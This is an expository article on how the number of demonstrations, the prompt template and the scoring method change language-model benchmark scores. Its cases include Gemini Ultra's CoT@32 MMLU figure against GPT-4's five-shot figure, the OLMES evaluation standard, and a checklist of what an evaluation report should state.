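Scores labeled "5-shot" may not all use the same five questions or the same template. In StepFun's comparison with rival base models, the 5-shot MMLU row combines StepFun's own result, scores that other developers published for their models, and DeepSeek scores that StepFun copied from a report by a third company, Xiaomi. Yandex instead ran every model in its main comparison itself, after checking that its procedure roughly reproduced published results.

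The number of demonstrations can still greatly affect base models' scores. Yandex tested four base models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with one worked demonstration and with none. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Base model | One demonstration | None |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
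| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | close to 0 |

The first three models score about the same with a demonstration, but without one Yandex's model leads Nemotron by almost 26 points. Yandex used random sampling only in the zero-shot test, so the demonstration may not account for the whole difference. The tests use programming problems rather than exam questions, but the results show that some base models of 2026 still depend heavily on demonstrations while others do better without them.

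### Arguments for few-shot prompts

In the first preprint of C-Eval, Huang and colleagues reported five-shot results and defended the choice "from a developer's perspective". A base model may have strong abilities but follow bare instructions poorly. They argued that light instruction tuning can fix this, so a developer choosing a model to build on should look at the few-shot score, which shows what the model could do after tuning.

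If this argument is right, a base model's few-shot score should be closer than its zero-shot score to the tuned version's zero-shot score. That was true of six of the seven pairs of base and tuned models compared earlier on C-Eval, CFinBench and the US medical licensing material. In those six, the base model's few-shot score differed from the tuned model's zero-shot score by 1.8 points on average, while its zero-shot score differed by 6.8. The exception is GPT-4, whose base version outscored the released version even without demonstrations. The argument therefore holds up fairly well for choosing a base model, but it gives no reason to use five demonstrations on a model that is already tuned.

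In a paper comparing how models and people handle nested grammar, Lampinen (2022) argued that a base model's failure to answer a bare question is poor evidence that it can't do the task. The model has only learned to imitate many kinds of text, and a bare question doesn't indicate that an examiner wants the answer. As Webson and colleagues quote him, the model might continue with a blank line for someone to fill in, or "jokes mocking the question".

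Webson and colleagues agreed that few-shot prompts are probably the more productive way to study what a model can do. They noted that people in psychology experiments usually get practice trials too, and that their own test was somewhat contrived because each person answered a single question with no practice. But they cautioned that few-shot prompts are less controlled, because the experimenter also has to consider how the demonstrations affect the model.

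Their small pilot study shows the problem in people. Students answered 32 questions and learned after each one whether they were right, but the marks were based on a different task from the one in the instructions. A student told to judge paraphrases soon worked out the real task from the marks. Of the students told to judge grammar, one worked it out and another stayed confused and scored much lower. Eight participants are too few to show how common either reaction is.

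Lampinen's argument is strongest for a base model given a bare question. Instruction tuning weakens it, as Webson and colleagues recognised, and so does a clear instruction.

### Arguments for zero-shot prompts

OpenAI's *simple-evals* uses zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts with simple instructions, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", which OpenAI considers closer to how people use chat models. OpenAI describes few-shot prompts and role-playing prompts ("You are an expert software programmer") as carryovers from testing base models and models that followed instructions badly.

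OpenAI's claim that zero-shot prompts are closer to real use is plausible, since few people put five solved questions before their own. But someone asking a tax question rarely asks for only a letter in reply, so the claim supports a zero-shot test with reasoning rather than an answer-only one. The four lettered options are also unrealistic, so the same argument, applied consistently, would favour free response.

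Yandex found another reason to be cautious about demonstrations when one changed which fact an experimental model gave. When asked how old various dead writers were, the model gave ages. But after one demonstration stating that Pushkin was born in 1799, it answered the same question about Lermontov with his year of birth, "1814", instead of his age. Yandex traced the problem to repetitive question-and-answer pairs in the training data. After it rewrote those pairs in more varied ways, the problem disappeared on the examples tested.

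Another example from the same experiments favours using demonstrations. The model was asked an ambiguously worded Russian question about how long crows incubate their eggs. It gave the number of eggs with no demonstrations, the breeding season with one, and the right kind of answer with two. These are single examples from free-response questions, where a model has more ways to misread the question than when it is given four options.

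### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

A headline that compares scores from different prompts can lead readers to rank the models wrongly if they assume the test was the same. In the best-known case, Google announced in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. Google labeled the GPT-4 figure "5-shot" and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

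Gemini's 90.0% came from a method called CoT@32. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the description in Google's technical report, which amounts to this procedure:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought for a question, each ending in an answer.
2. If enough of them agree, their shared answer counts. Google set the required level of agreement beforehand on separate questions.
3. If too few agree, the program discards them all and takes the answer that the model gives without reasoning.

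The technical report also included five-shot scores for both models, and patrickvonplaten listed them side by side in *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a Hugging Face discussion.

| Comparison | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's headline | 90.0 (CoT@32) | 86.4 (five-shot) | +3.6 |
| Same kind of prompt | 83.7 (five-shot) | 86.4 (five-shot) | −2.7 |

GPT-4's score is the same in both rows, so the 6.3-point change in the gap between the models comes entirely from Gemini's prompt. Gemini's five-shot deficit to GPT-4 is about six standard errors on an exam of 14,042 questions, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Gemini's 0.2-point lead over human experts is much less secure, because it is smaller than one standard error and becomes a six-point deficit under the five-shot prompt.

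Gemini also came out ahead when both models used CoT@32, as the news site The Decoder noted, so GPT-4 was not simply the better model. The two prompts used on both models ranked them in opposite orders because Gemini gained much more than GPT-4 from repeated reasoning. A buyer willing to pay for 32 chains of thought per question had reason to prefer Gemini, and one who wanted an immediate letter had reason to prefer GPT-4, but the headline comparison addressed neither case.

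Gemini's lower score later appeared in the opposite kind of mixed comparison. The results table in *simple-evals* lists OpenAI's own zero-shot chain-of-thought scores on MMLU alongside a score of 83.7% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which matches Google's five-shot figure. OpenAI marks the rival scores as "reported" and their prompts as "unknown".

### The OLMES standard

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Ai2, proposes the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, a fixed procedure for testing base models. It starts with a collection of published scores on the science test ARC-Challenge. Two of its sources, Hugging Face's leaderboard and Meta's model card for Llama 3, used 25 demonstrations, but the leaderboard used cloze scoring, in which the model never sees the options together, while the model card used lettered options.

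| Source of the scores | Demonstrations | Form | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Model card | 25 | Lettered | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | Lettered | 67.3 | 79.3 |

The two models score about the same on the leaderboard but 11 points apart on the model card. Both results could appear as "25-shot ARC-Challenge", so stating the number of demonstrations isn't enough to tell them apart.

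OLMES covers ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and specifies the prompts in advance. Every model gets the same five demonstrations for a task, selected by hand from the training questions to avoid bad examples and spread the right answers over the letters. OLMES also fixes the template, including its spacing. Many models use one token for a letter at the start of a line and another for the same letter after a space, so OLMES puts a space before each option's label to match the token that the model has to produce after "Answer:".

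Unusually, OLMES tests each model in both the lettered and the cloze form and keeps the higher score. It includes the cloze form for weak base models that can't yet answer by letter, but this form understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% in the cloze form. An early version of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already rising.

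Cloze scores also depend on how the program adjusts for the length and rarity of an option's wording. For MMLU, OLMES divides the log-probability of an option by its number of characters. For ARC-Challenge, it uses

score = ln P(option | question) − ln P(option | "Answer:")

The second term is the option's probability without the question. Subtracting it keeps "whirlpool bath" from scoring lower than "bathtub" merely because it is a rarer phrase.

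Keeping the higher score means a ranking may compare models on different tasks, with one model's lettered score set against another's cloze score. The rule also favours lucky results. If a model's true accuracy were 60% in both forms, and the two results on 1,000 questions varied independently, the higher one would average about 60.9%. This bias matters little when a model's scores in the two forms differ by 25 points, but more when two models are a point apart.

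### Adoption and revision since 2024

Ai2 has kept using OLMES. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* applied both forms and the better-score rule. *Olmo 3* (2025) used a much larger set of tests but still followed Gu and colleagues for tasks that rank the text of the options. In June 2026 Ai2 released *olmo-eval*, a set of tools for testing models during development, which it says extends OLMES with support for agents and multi-turn conversations.

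Some users of OLMES have changed its procedure. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small base model, follows OLMES but gives its separate MMLU score in lettered form only, to save computation. Omitting the cloze form loses information that OLMES was meant to supply. The report's comparison model, OLMo 2 1B, gets 26.9% on MMLU in the lettered form, barely above chance. In the original OLMES results, an earlier Ai2 model of the same size scored 33.4% in the cloze form.

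The name OLMES also covers more settings than it once did. The 2024 standard covered only base models with five demonstrations, and Gu and colleagues left chain-of-thought for future work. The software now includes zero-shot chain-of-thought as a standard setting for MMLU, and *Native Reasoning Models* used that setting. Saying that a score "follows OLMES" therefore no longer identifies the prompt. StepFun and Yandex describe their own procedures, so OLMES is an established standard around Ai2's models but has not become the common standard that Gu and colleagues hoped for.

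### What a report has to state

A report should give a model's exact version as well as its name. In *simple-evals*, three dated versions of GPT-4o score between 85.7% and 88.7% on MMLU, and the newest scores lowest. For a reasoning model, the report should also give the reasoning setting. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 67.6% on GPQA at the low setting and 77.2% at the high setting, although its MMLU score differed by only two points between the two.

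The number of demonstrations should be checked against the results tables, because GPT-4's averages on the medical licensing questions were mislabelled. The report should also give the source of the demonstrations, print the whole template and describe any changes to the questions. StepFun found a stray space before the right option in 470 of 12,102 MMLU-Pro questions and removed it. A model that would otherwise get 60% right would gain about 1.6 points if it exploited the space perfectly.

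Evaluators should describe scoring rules in the same detail, because different test programs have produced MMLU scores 15 points apart for the same model. If the model generates text, they should report the token limit, whether hidden reasoning was on, and the number of invalid replies. They should also report how many runs they averaged. Lambert reports that repeated runs of 14 models, done during work on Olmo 3, had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA. He advises treating a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise.

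All this fits in a few lines. An entry for an invented base model might read:

```
Model:           Heron-2 base, release of 3 March 2026
Exam:            MMLU test set, 14,042 questions, unaltered,
                 average over 57 subjects
Demonstrations:  5 per subject, from MMLU's own set, fixed order
Template:        original opening line, options as " A.",
                 ends with "Answer:" (full text in appendix)
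Scoring:         most probable of the four letter tokens
Reasoning:       none
Invalid replies: impossible under this rule;
                 mean option mass 0.97 (zero-shot 0.61)
Accuracy:        71.4% (zero-shot, same template: 68.9%)
```

The zero-shot figures require one more run, without the demonstrations. Readers can then compare the two sets of figures and see that the five demonstrations raised the score by 2.5 points and made the model much more likely to answer with a letter.
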